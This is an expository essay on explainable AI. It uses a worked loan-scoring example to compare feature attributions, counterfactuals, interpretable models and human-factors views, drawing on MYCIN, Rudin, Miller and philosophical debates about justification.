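# Whether explaining AI decisions is a machine learning problem or a human-factors problem

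## What it means to explain an AI decision, and to whom

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that builds and tests explanations of what AI systems do. It exists largely because of machine learning, in which a program derives its own rule from past cases instead of following one a person wrote. The resulting rule, called a model, can be so large that not even its makers can trace how an input becomes an output. Lenders use models to score loan applications and hospitals use them to suggest diagnoses, and the people affected want reasons. This demand dates back at least to the 1970s, when the medical program MYCIN already had an explanation component, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025).

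Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation of an AI decision useful. Those who take the machine learning view focus on whether a person can read the model and whether the method used to explain it accurately reports what the model did. Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines and tasks to fit people. Supporters of the human-factors view focus on who is asking for the explanation, how they will use it, what risks are involved, and the institution in which they are asking.

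### One refused loan

A lender scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 560 points:

score = 500 + 2 × income in thousands + 5 × years at current address − 40 × missed payments

One applicant earns 40 thousand, has lived at the same address for four years and has missed two payments. The score is 500 + 80 + 20 − 80 = 520. Why does the lender refuse the loan?

One common kind of answer is a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. It needs something to compare the applicant with. The average applicant at this lender earns 45 thousand, has lived at the same address for six years, has 0.5 missed payments, and scores 600, so the attribution has to account for a difference of 80 points.

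| Input | Applicant | Average | Difference × weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 45 | −5 × 2 | −10 |
| Years at address | 4 | 6 | −2 × 5 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 × −40 | −60 |
| Score | 520 | 600 | | −80 |

The missed payments account for most of the unfavorable result. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, gives the same three shares for a formula that only adds up its terms, provided it treats the inputs as independent.

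A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. The applicant is 40 points short. One fewer missed payment, 20 thousand more income, or eight more years at the same address would each have brought the score to exactly 560, as would many combinations of smaller changes. Somebody has to choose which of these to tell the applicant, and some are more useful than others. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, distinguishes counterfactuals in general from "actionable recourse", meaning changes that the person could really make. The applicant can't undo a missed payment but might find a better-paid job.

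Both answers are correct, because the attribution measures distance from the average applicant and the counterfactual measures distance from the pass mark. Income can therefore account for only 10 of the 80 points in the attribution even though more income alone would have reversed the decision. If we use the same formula but compare our applicant with someone who earns 60 thousand and is otherwise identical, income accounts for the whole gap of 40 points.

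Ordinary readers have trouble keeping these answers apart. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, trained a small neural network on real credit data and presented it as a system for deciding on credit-limit increases. They asked four questions: which inputs mattered most, whether a given input helped or hurt, what would happen if that input rose, and what the applicant could change to reach a higher score. An attribution is enough to answer the first two, and a counterfactual only the last. In an online study with 316 participants, those who saw only an attribution correctly answered 67.6% of the questions it could settle, but recognised only 28.7% of the questions it could not. Mostly they worked out an answer anyway. One participant in an earlier round of interviews reasoned that some inputs had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase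 them". Following that reasoning with the table above would mean missing more payments. Common sense prevents the mistake here, but it would help much less with an input like the number of open credit lines.

The example also helps define two terms that the dispute depends on. The lender's formula is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines the term more loosely, as a model whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the field, and doubts that a single definition could cover every field. If the lender had used a large neural network, there would be no formula to read, and the lender would need a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards.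 Attributions and counterfactuals usually come from such methods, but with the lender's formula anyone can check them by hand.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. The shares of −10, −10 and −60 are a local explanation, meaning that they explain one decision, while the weights of 2, 5 and −40 are a global explanation, which covers the whole model. A local explanation should not be applied to other applicants, because the shares can change. Missed payments have a share of −60 here but would have a share of +20 for an applicant who had none.

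Finally, an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did. Martens and colleagues give an example of an unfaithful explanation from credit scoring, which cites employment stability although the model doesn't use it. An explanation can also be unfaithful even if it matches most of the model's decisions. Suppose a post-hoc method summarised our lender's decisions as "refuses people who rent". If renters move house often, that summary might match most of the refusals, but it would still misdescribe the formula, which has no input for renting. Rudin makes this point about models that predict re-arrest, where a summary based on race can match the outputs of a model that uses only age and criminal history.

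### Four people ask about the same refusal

*TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) sorts the people who want explanations into four groups: the system's builders, people who use it to make decisions, people affected by those decisions, and regulators. Each group would ask something different about the score of 520.

The developer wants to know whether the formula is any good. They ask, for example, why a missed payment takes 40 points off the score rather than 25, and whether people with two missed payments really default more often or the training data contained too few of them to tell. The single refusal is at best a test case for these questions. The developer needs the weights, the data and the error rates, and can understand all of them.

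The loan officer has to decide whether to stand behind the refusal, and so needs to know what the model leaves out. The formula takes off 80 points for the two missed payments even if both fell in the month when the applicant's employer collapsed. Rudin counts this in favour of interpretable models, because an officer who can see what a model considers can judge how far outside information should change the result. That is very hard with a black box (a model that nobody can read). The loan officer's role may also be two jobs. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) use a loan application to distinguish a customer-facing employee who passes on the decision from a more senior one who set the policy behind it.

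The applicant wants to know what to do next and whether the lender acted fairly. A counterfactual helps with what to do next. To judge fairness, the applicant may simply want to check the facts, since if one of those missed payments is a clerical error, the true score is 560 and the loan should go through. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The formula fully answers the first question, but the second is about the world, and the formula is no evidence on whether people who moved recently are worse at repaying. Górski similarly distinguishes an account of how a system reached its result from a justification of that result. Our applicant could follow every step above and still not know why years at an address should count at all.

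A regulator cares less about this applicant than about the pattern across thousands. Young people and recent immigrants are likely to have few years at their current address, so the formula may mark them down even though it has no input for age or origin. To see this, the regulator needs the global weights and the refusal rates for different groups, because a share of −10 in one person's attribution won't reveal it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites guidance from insurance supervisors that firms should fit the depth of an explanation to its reader, because auditors and supervisors need more technical information than policyholders do.

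One long document would not serve everybody, partly because of its length. Hind and colleagues argue that applicants have the least tolerance for complexity and industry terms, so the developer's version would be lost on them. But the interests of the four also conflict. Martens and colleagues note that a counterfactual can reveal a lender's private threshold. The counterfactuals for our applicant reveal more than that, because comparing the first two shows that one missed payment counts as much as 20 thousand of income. Tomsett and colleagues add that a lender may fear that applicants who understand the system will game it, for instance by overstating how long they have lived somewhere. The regulator needs exactly the details that the lender would rather keep from applicants, and better writing does not remove that conflict.

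The list of four is still a rough tool. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that such lists conflate what people do with what they know. For example, an auditor with little training in machine learning may still want the case-by-case detail that these lists reserve for developers. Tomsett and colleagues count six roles, one of them for the earlier applicants whose records trained the model. The boundaries also shift within companies. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) found that what counts as interpretable depends on a practitioner's role in the organisation, and that colleagues negotiate it as a project goes on.

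### The two views and what each predicts

Rudin gives the machine learning view in its strongest form. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin argues, lenders and courts should use interpretable models, which supply their own explanations, instead of attaching post-hoc explanations to black boxes. A post-hoc explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because if it were, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original. And if it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. The first point works better against summaries of a whole model than against explanations of single decisions, since the three shares in the table describe one refusal exactly without reproducing the formula. The second point still holds, because we know the shares are right only by reading the formula, and a customer whose lender uses a neural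 network has no such check.

Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) argue for the human-factors view in *Sensible AI*. They claim that current approaches "will always fall short" of helping people rely on AI systems safely, because those approaches try to improve the explanation and neglect the person who receives it. They imagine a doctor using a diagnostic system with good explanation tools. The tools show which symptoms drove the prediction, but not that the patient's other symptoms are fluctuating, that the training data included few patients like this one, or that the nurses have noticed something relevant in the visiting family. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) think large language models, the systems behind chatbots, strengthen the case because ordinary users have even less chance of examining their inner workings.

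Hind and colleagues propose a method that goes far in fitting explanations to their audience. An expert labels each training case with a reason, such as "insufficient salary", and the system learns to predict the reason along with the decision. The explanation is certain to be in the audience's language, but nothing in the method guarantees that salary determined the decision when the system gives that reason. A supporter of the machine learning view would say that this is the danger of fitting explanations to an audience.

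Official definitions show the same split. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that US regulators define explainability in terms of how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as enabling affected people to understand how the system arrived at an outcome. A system can meet the US definition even if nobody reads the explanation.

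Few people hold either view in a pure form. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) argue that understanding depends on the recipient's background knowledge and situation, but they also warn that post-hoc methods can be untrue to the model. People still disagree about which of these matters more. The loan example cannot settle the dispute, but it shows where the disagreement lies. The formula fits on one line and every number above is true, which satisfies the machine learning view completely, yet four people still need four different answers. Those answers must also be true. If the lender wrongly blamed employment stability, the applicant might stay for years in a badly paid job to improve a score that doesn't take stability into account, however well the explanation was tailored to the applicant's needs.

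If the machine learning view is right, more faithful methods should make explanations more useful for most people and most tasks. It would count against this view if people did no better with a faithful explanation than with an unfaithful one. If the human-factors view is right, the same method should help in one setting and fail in another, even when it is equally faithful in both. This second prediction is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy, because results vary between settings for many reasons, and researchers can blame the context after any failure. It becomes a serious test when they say beforehand which settings should help. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl et al., 2025) comes close to doing so by matching counterfactuals to people such as doctors, bankers, patients and customers, and attributions to developers and auditors. That pairing is based on what each group knows and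 wants, so it still needs to be tested on people.

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the UK's financial regulator gave each of 8,860 adults one of four explanations and asked them to judge invented credit decisions, some of them wrong. People who saw an overview of the data available to the algorithm did best on average. The overview helped them challenge flawed logic, such as the algorithm failing to use a relevant fact, but made them worse at noticing that the data itself was incorrect. The human-factors view predicts such mixed effects. More information about the algorithm's inner workings made people more confident but worse at judging the decisions on average, which counts against the idea that a fuller view of the model helps by itself. The experiment doesn't test faithfulness, however, because the fuller explanations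 were also longer, and the extra reading may have hidden the errors.

Other kinds of evidence test different parts of the two predictions. Arguments, including those from the psychology of explanation, can establish what an explanation would have to do, but not how often real ones do it. Technical tests measure whether a method is faithful, which is the first thing to establish on the machine learning view, but they involve no readers. Experiments on people measure usefulness, and pooling many of them shows whether the benefit is consistent or varies with the task and the audience. Studies of organisations can show whether anyone reads the explanation once a system is in use. Legal duties to explain are evidence of what institutions demand, which may not be what helps. Attempts to contest decisions come closest to testing what our applicant cares about, which is whether a person with a wrong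 entry on the record can use the explanation to get the refusal overturned.

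## The arguments over what an explanation must start from

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had nearly everything that supporters of the machine learning view ask for. People could read its rules, and its explanations accurately showed which rules it used. But those explanations turned out to be of little use for teaching medical students.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

MYCIN helped doctors identify the organism behind a serious infection and choose a treatment. Its designers wanted it to explain its actions because experts and non-experts are both more likely to accept a program that can do so, according to *Methods for Generating Explanations* by Scott, Clancey and colleagues. MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules. One rule covered patients who had bacterial meningitis and were taking corticosteroids, when the only evidence so far was circumstantial. It listed the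 organisms that might be responsible, each with a number, such as 0.4 for E. coli and 0.2 for Klebsiella.

During a consultation the program asked questions, and the doctor could type WHY in reply. If it asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weak defences against infection, the answer to the first WHY was that this would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. The answer to the second was that immunosuppression had a bearing on whether the patient had received corticosteroids, and a third WHY led to the steroids rule and the search for the organism. The program composed these answers by looking up which rule had prompted the question and what that rule would establish. The answers were faithful to its reasoning because the same rules produced the diagnosis.

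In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey describes an attempt to reuse MYCIN's explanations in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. The explanations helped students surprisingly little. For example, one rule prevented MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug collects in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule contained neither fact. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey remembers puzzling over this rule in 1975 because he knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

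Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. Support is the evidence or causal story behind a rule, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth. Structure is how concepts relate to each other (nothing in MYCIN recorded that E. coli is a bacterium). Strategy is the plan behind the order of the questions. If MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids, a student would naturally look for a medical reason, but there was none, because the program tried its rules in the order in which people had entered them. An explanation that reported this would have been faithful but would not have helped the student learn to diagnose.

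The numbers were also easy to misread. According to Clancey, they partly reflected how important it was to consider an organism when choosing a treatment. A student who saw 0.4 next to E. coli would probably take it for just a probability.

Adding more detail would not have solved the problem, because there is no natural place to stop. A full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey concluded that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose of the explanation and on what the listener already knows, and that it often helps to be more general. For example, one rule linked a low white blood cell count directly to E. coli and two other bacteria. The rule makes more sense to a student who hears that a low count is a form of immunosuppression, which weakens the body's defences so that bacteria already living in the body can cause an infection.

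Clancey gives an example of a false explanation that is still useful. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the idea. It's still a good memory aid, but it would be a bad basis for designing a drug.

MYCIN is a counterexample to the claim that a readable model with faithful explanations is enough for everybody, but it doesn't establish much more than that. Clancey's evidence comes from a close analysis of the rules, not an experiment, and it concerns students who wanted to learn medicine. A doctor who only wanted to check whether MYCIN had the patient's medication right could ask the program.

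We also need to apply the lesson carefully to modern models. The reasons missing from MYCIN existed in textbooks, although Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. If a model has learned from past loans that a year at the same address is worth 5 points, nobody had a reason for that number, and someone would have to investigate whether there is one.

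Large modern models also lack anything like MYCIN's trace. Ehsan and Riedl ask how knowing what activates neuron #2142 would help a high-school student who uses ChatGPT for homework. They're right that it wouldn't. A fact about one neuron gives the student nothing to check, whereas MYCIN's traces were about steroids and meningitis, which a doctor can check against the patient. MYCIN shows that people need more than a faithful trace, but it doesn't show that they can do without one.

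### From human conversation to machine explanation

Psychologists have found that explanations between people also depend on what the listener wants to know. In *Explainable AI is dead! Long live explainable AI!*, Miller concludes from their research that explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

Explanations are contrastive because people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Miller illustrates this with a small table of creatures in which a fly has six legs, two wings and five eyes. If somebody asks why it is a fly, all of these features matter. If they ask why it is a fly rather than a beetle, only the eyes matter, because the beetle in the table also has six legs and two wings but has two eyes. Similarly, our loan applicant might ask why the lender refused them but approved their sister. If the sister has the same income and years at her address but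 no missed payments, she scores 600, and the applicant's missed payments fully explain the different decisions.

Every event has countless causes, and people select only a few when they explain it. Miller takes an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a Mr Jones drives home along the shore for the view, instead of taking his usual road, and dies in a crash. People who imagine how Jones might have survived tend to focus on the unusual route, although the crash also depended on many other things.

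Finally, explanations are social. Miller quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton, who remarked that "someone explains something to someone" and that explaining therefore follows the rules of conversation. A chart of forty feature attributions that is the same for every reader fits none of these descriptions.

In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) turn similar findings into advice for designers. Clancey co-wrote the paper more than forty years after joining the MYCIN project. They hold that a text or picture should be judged by whether it improves the user's mental model, or understanding of how the system works, and that neither is an explanation in itself. Users build that model actively, by explaining the system to themselves with whatever material they have. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023) make this the first of their twelve principles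 in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*.

A good mental model of a system includes the limits beyond which the system stops working well, so Mueller and colleagues want designers to show users how a system fails as well as how it succeeds. By 1993 Clancey had the same idea about MYCIN. Before moving on to GUIDON, he would have given students the original program, challenged them to find cases in the clinic that defeated it, and asked them to explain why it failed.

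The principles also cover when to explain. People mostly want an explanation when something surprises them, so a permanent panel of reasons may only be clutter. Mueller and colleagues cite Lamia Alam's test of a simulated diagnosis system, in which explanations changed users' trust and satisfaction only when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis.

Mueller and colleagues recommend a "Self-Explanation Scorecard" for designers, with eight levels. Highlighting the features that a system used is only one level above offering no explanation. Showing its decision rules or how it weighs information comes fifth, followed by examples of failures, then comparisons (including counterfactuals), and finally diagnoses of why the failures happened. The scorecard ranks the levels by the complexity of the reasoning they support. Mueller and colleagues don't claim that a higher level will always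 work better, and the scorecard is a list of plausible guesses that still need testing.

Findings about how people explain things to each other are a safer guide for designers of machine explanations when they describe the listener than when they describe the speaker. The listener is human in both cases, so limited attention and contrastive questions should carry over, but the speaker is now a machine. When a loan officer mentions only the missed payments, the applicant can assume that the officer knows about the other factors and thinks they matter less. Giving that reason also puts the officer under some pressure to be consistent, because it would be awkward to approve the next applicant who has missed as many payments. A post-hoc method can generate the same explanation without weighing the other factors, and the explanation does not constrain the model's later decisions.

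People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to which explanations are true. Miller borrows a puzzle from a 1993 study by the psychologists Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall. Somebody has gained weight, feels tired and has nausea. There is an 80% chance that they have stopped exercising, which would explain the weight gain, a 50% chance that they have mononucleosis, which would explain the fatigue, and a 50% chance that they have a stomach virus, which would explain the nausea. Pregnancy would explain all three symptoms and has a probability of 15%. If the separate causes are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, so together they are more likely than pregnancy. Yet some people prefer a single cause that explains a lot, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, and some will accept an explanation with gaps in its reasoning. A method that catered to these preferences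 could produce wrong explanations that people like.

Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that a contrast may be useful only to someone who already has an idea of how the system normally behaves. An applicant who has never seen a successful application may learn little from hearing how theirs differs from one.

Miller has also come to doubt that explaining recommendations is the right goal, since explainable AI has not improved people's decisions much. Miller says this is partly because designers wrongly assume people pay attention to a machine's recommendations and explanations. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which sets out the evidence for and against a hypothesis the user picks, such as a doctor's hypothesis that a skin lesion is melanoma, without recommending a decision. This suits the way experts work, but the evidence also has to be right, and a doctor cannot judge that from how well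 the display fits the task.

### The case for models that people can read

Rudin argues for interpretable models because a post-hoc explanation can suit its audience and still be wrong without anyone noticing.

LIME, one of the best-known post-hoc methods, shows how such errors arise. It makes many slightly altered copies of one applicant's data, runs them through the model, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results. The applicant then sees the weights. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) compares this to drawing a straight line that touches a curve at one point. The line can approximate the curve well near that point, but it cannot follow the curve everywhere.

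Suppose a lender's neural network awards 20 × √income points for income in thousands. At an income of 25 thousand, the slope of this curve is 2, so the explanation would be that every extra thousand adds 2 points. An applicant who took this literally would expect a rise to 100 thousand to add 150 points, but it would add only 100, taking the points for income from 100 to 200. The explanation is accurate for small changes but badly wrong for the large change that the applicant may need.

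SHAP, the attribution method from the loan example, has a different limitation, which is that its shares add up to the right total without describing the steps the model took to reach it. Babic and colleagues illustrate the idea behind SHAP with a shared taxi. If Alice, who has the better customer rating, books first, the fare is 10 dollars and Bob adds another 10 by joining. If Bob books first, the fare is 15 dollars and Alice adds 5. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice a share of (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.50 dollars and Bob a share of (10 + 15) / 2 = 12.50 dollars. That is a sensible way to split 20 dollars, but the taxi company never calculated either number. The shares in the loan example did match the model's calculation, but this isn't guaranteed for a neural network. Technical tests are needed to find out how often this matters in practice.

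Rudin's proposal avoids these problems where people can build a good interpretable model. Babic and colleagues support it for such cases but doubt that it scales. An image or a long text contains so many inputs that a simple model that performs as well as a complex one may be hard to find, and may sometimes not exist. So the proposal is more practical for a lender with a dozen columns of data than for a hospital that analyses scans.

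A harder objection is that people may fail to understand a model they can read. One of MYCIN's rules divided the protein level in a patient's spinal fluid into five ranges, each with its own numbers for or against different types of infection. Clancey calls the rule formidable, although nothing in it was secret. An expert summarised it in one sentence: below 40, think of viral infections, and above 100, think of bacterial or fungal infections or tuberculosis. Mueller and colleagues argue more generally that making an algorithm visible can never be enough, because the user may still not understand how it works. In 1993 Clancey went further and described a "glass box" as a relation between a design and the practices of a community, so the same system can be clear to one group and opaque to another.

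Rudin could reply that the protein rule may not have been interpretable for students, since part of Rudin's definition requires an interpretable model to be useful to someone. But this reply concedes much to the human-factors view, which starts by asking who the model must be useful to. Rudin's argument still identifies one advantage of readable models that better communication can't supply. A person who misunderstands a readable model can check their understanding against the model itself, which isn't possible with a wrong explanation of a black box.

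### Whether a reliable system needs explaining at all

Some philosophers argue that demanding explanations is a mistake, because people may use a reliable enough system for high-stakes decisions without understanding it. Buijsman (2026) discusses three versions of this argument and replies to them in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*.

Alex London draws his argument from medicine, where doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. London argues that if hospitals choose a less accurate system because they can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need.

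Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor is justified in believing an AI system's results if the process behind them produces trustworthy results most of the time. This standard requires more than a good test score. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might score well on a test but would still fail the standard, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

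Krishnan addresses the worry that opaque models hide discrimination. We can compare the results of a lender's model across groups to see whether it disadvantages one of them, and developers have techniques for correcting bias without understanding the model. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, are also sceptical of a general right to an explanation, though they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes.

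The comparison with medicine is good up to a point. People don't need to know how a drug works if large trials have shown that patients who take it get better. But an accuracy test measures only how often a model's output is correct, not what happens to patients. If a doctor acts on the output, the test leaves out the doctor's part in the treatment. London's argument also assumes that hospitals must give up accuracy to get explanations, but Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between the two.

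Buijsman grants, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Buijsman cites an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Those who had advice from a system that was right 86% of the time were themselves right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without the advice. The system's accuracy did not carry over to people's decisions, so even someone who cares only about outcomes has to consider more than accuracy.

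Buijsman has more trouble showing that explanations would fix this, and acknowledges that attributions and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement in most experiments. Buijsman replies that these methods had not really given participants an understanding of the system, since participants were no better at predicting what it would do. On this view, we can learn little from the experiments about what real understanding would achieve. This may be correct, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because any explanation that fails to help can be dismissed as not having produced understanding. A few studies did find less overreliance when researchers designed explanations to make the AI's answers easier to check, and these are better evidence for Buijsman's position than the reinterpretation of the failures.

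Explanations could also improve outcomes after a decision by helping people correct mistakes. An applicant who sees the data can dispute a wrong fact, but to dispute the reasoning they need to know what it was. Developers can sometimes work out the reasoning from the errors alone. When Tesla's software misclassified the full moon as an amber traffic light, the colour and shape made the cause fairly obvious, but many errors are subtler.

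Other philosophers whom Buijsman discusses would want explanations even if explanations changed no outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to represent their own interests, which requires knowing the rules that others apply to them. Seth Lazar argues that people who hold power over others through AI owe them explanations, because power exercised without explanation is not democratically legitimate. Given these arguments, London's appeal to better results is incomplete, but we can't determine from them how much accuracy to give up when a patient's life is at stake.

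Buijsman's solution is to require an explanation of the decision, but not necessarily of the model. One AI system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and further tests. Doctors make the diagnosis and can explain it entirely through the test results. A health insurer uses a model to approve strong claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI advice. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get an explanation from the employee who rejected it.

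Our lender could do the same by approving everyone above 560 points automatically and giving the other applications to a loan officer who doesn't see the score. The applicant with 520 points would get a decision made and explained by a person. But the lender would lose the model's help on the applications that are hardest to judge, and if the officer is worse at judging them than the model, some applicants would get a better explanation but a worse decision.

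The arrangement also leaves some decisions unexplained. Buijsman's third example is a Swedish breast-screening trial in which one radiologist and one AI system examined each woman's images independently, and either could trigger further tests. This made screening more sensitive and saved a lot of work. But when only the AI flags a woman, the radiologist has seen no reason to call her back and can't tell her why she has to come. Doctors will be able to explain the eventual diagnosis, but not the frightening letter calling her in, and Buijsman acknowledges that false alarms can have very serious consequences.

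Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate process that people can explain. This leaves much of London's position intact, but London would have to measure the results of everyone who works with a model rather than the model's accuracy.

### Causes, reasons and justifications

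Suppose the lender writes to our applicant, "We refused your loan because you missed two payments." If a loan officer made the decision, the applicant will take this as the officer's reason. The officer believes that missed payments are a bad sign and doesn't want to lose the lender's money. If a model made the decision, the sentence can be true only in a different sense, because a model has no beliefs or preferences.

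In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues against presenting XAI output as a model's reasons, a practice John Zerilli and others have defended. In one family of theories, a reason is a mental state that causes an action, and Graff finds it unclear how anything inside a black box could play the role of valuing or approving of something. In the other family, giving someone's reasons means showing why the action seemed good from their point of view. That requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns, about whom one can ask further questions, such as why missed payments should matter. Graff thinks that "causal explanation" better describes what XAI offers, and that talk of reasons may lead users to rely too much on a system.

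Calling the explanations causal doesn't settle their status. Páez argues that philosophers can't simply apply their accounts of scientific explanation to deep neural networks as they would to any natural phenomenon, and that explainability in XAI has little in common with scientific explanation. Peters (2024) is more optimistic, arguing in *Living with Uncertainty* that XAI can provide publicly acceptable reasons for an opaque system's outputs. Peters and Graff need not contradict each other, since a thermometer reading can be a good reason to believe that it's cold even though the thermometer has no reasons of its own.

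Babic and colleagues build their proposal on a similar distinction between motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. They imagine a man who gives blood because he suspects he has a disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to a doctor without putting other patients at risk. Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods are supposed to provide motivating reasons but usually don't, and that people affected by a decision should get a justification instead.

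Babic and colleagues model the justification of decisions on the appeals court. An appeals judge assesses whether the trial judge's stated reasons support the decision, not what the trial judge was actually thinking. Similarly, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney needs to know whether his place is defensible given how urgently he and others need a transplant, how likely each operation is to succeed, and whether race or religion played any part. A list of feature weights would not show this. They consider a decision justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how it distributes expected benefits and harms. People have to make that case themselves, because the facts that a machine can learn from don't determine which moral principles to adopt.

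Both views tend to miss the question of whether a model's criteria are fair. If a loan applicant objects that years at an address should not count, the lender needs more than evidence about who repays. It also needs an argument that using this evidence is fair even though it counts against young people, and no explanation of the model can provide that argument.

Babic and colleagues go too far, though, when they treat the actual causes of a decision as mostly irrelevant. A lender with a discriminatory model could probably find a respectable justification for refusing almost any individual applicant. The appeals court comparison also has limits, since Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter. They also argue that understanding an algorithm doesn't always make people trust it, using the example of a transparent algorithm that allocates kidneys fairly except that it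 lowers the chances of people who drive red sports cars. But people who can read the algorithm can find the clause about sports cars and remove it, which supports Rudin's position.

One of their own examples shows why justification can't entirely replace explanation. A hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, then discovers that it turns away Black patients four times as often as White patients. The policy may be defensible if the White patients really are sicker, but not if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. The hospital has to find out which is true before it can justify the policy. Comparing later diagnoses across the two groups might be enough. If it isn't, someone will need a faithful explanation of how the measure works.

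## Tests of explanation methods without human subjects

The faithfulness of the hospital's explanation depends on the measure and the explanation, not on the doctors who read it. Researchers can therefore test explanation methods with only a model and a computer. These tests provide the strongest evidence for the machine learning view, because a false explanation misleads its readers regardless of their knowledge or goals.

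### How LIME and SHAP calculate an attribution

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain, for example, why a program sorted an online post into the category "atheism", LIME makes thousands of copies of the post with random words deleted and records the program's probability of "atheism" for each. It weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original post and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets 0.02. Finally, LIME fits a weighted sum to these probabilities, using only a few words so that people can read it.

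Ribeiro and colleagues used their explanation method, LIME, on a program that distinguished Christian posts from atheist ones with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words from the posts' headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. The program had learned a pattern peculiar to this collection of posts, and its accuracy score did not reveal the problem.

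The choice of σ, the width of the neighbourhood, can change the explanation. Suppose a lender's model ignores income up to 50 thousand and adds 4 points for every thousand above that. For an applicant earning 40 thousand, a narrow neighbourhood gives income a weight of zero and a wide one gives it a positive weight. The random copies also add noise, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model bends sharply even near the case. But LIME can measure how well its sum fits the copies, and a careful developer would report that figure.

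SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, which is close to Rudin's position, and they designed SHAP for models that are too complex for that. It starts from the model's average output and reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time. Each input gets the credit or blame for the change in the output when SHAP reveals it. If inputs interact, the order matters, as it did for Alice and Bob's taxi, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

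share of input i = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and f(S) is the output we would expect if we knew only the inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose a second lender uses a model with two inputs. An applicant with a good income and no missed payments scores 600. A low income alone costs 10 points and missed payments alone cost 30, but the two together cost 100, because the model treats the combination as especially risky. We compare an applicant who has both problems with one who has neither. With two inputs the fraction is always 1/2, so each share is a plain average of two numbers:

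| Order | Low income | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | −10 | −90 | −100 |
| Missed payments first | −70 | −30 | −100 |
| SHAP share | −40 | −60 | −100 |

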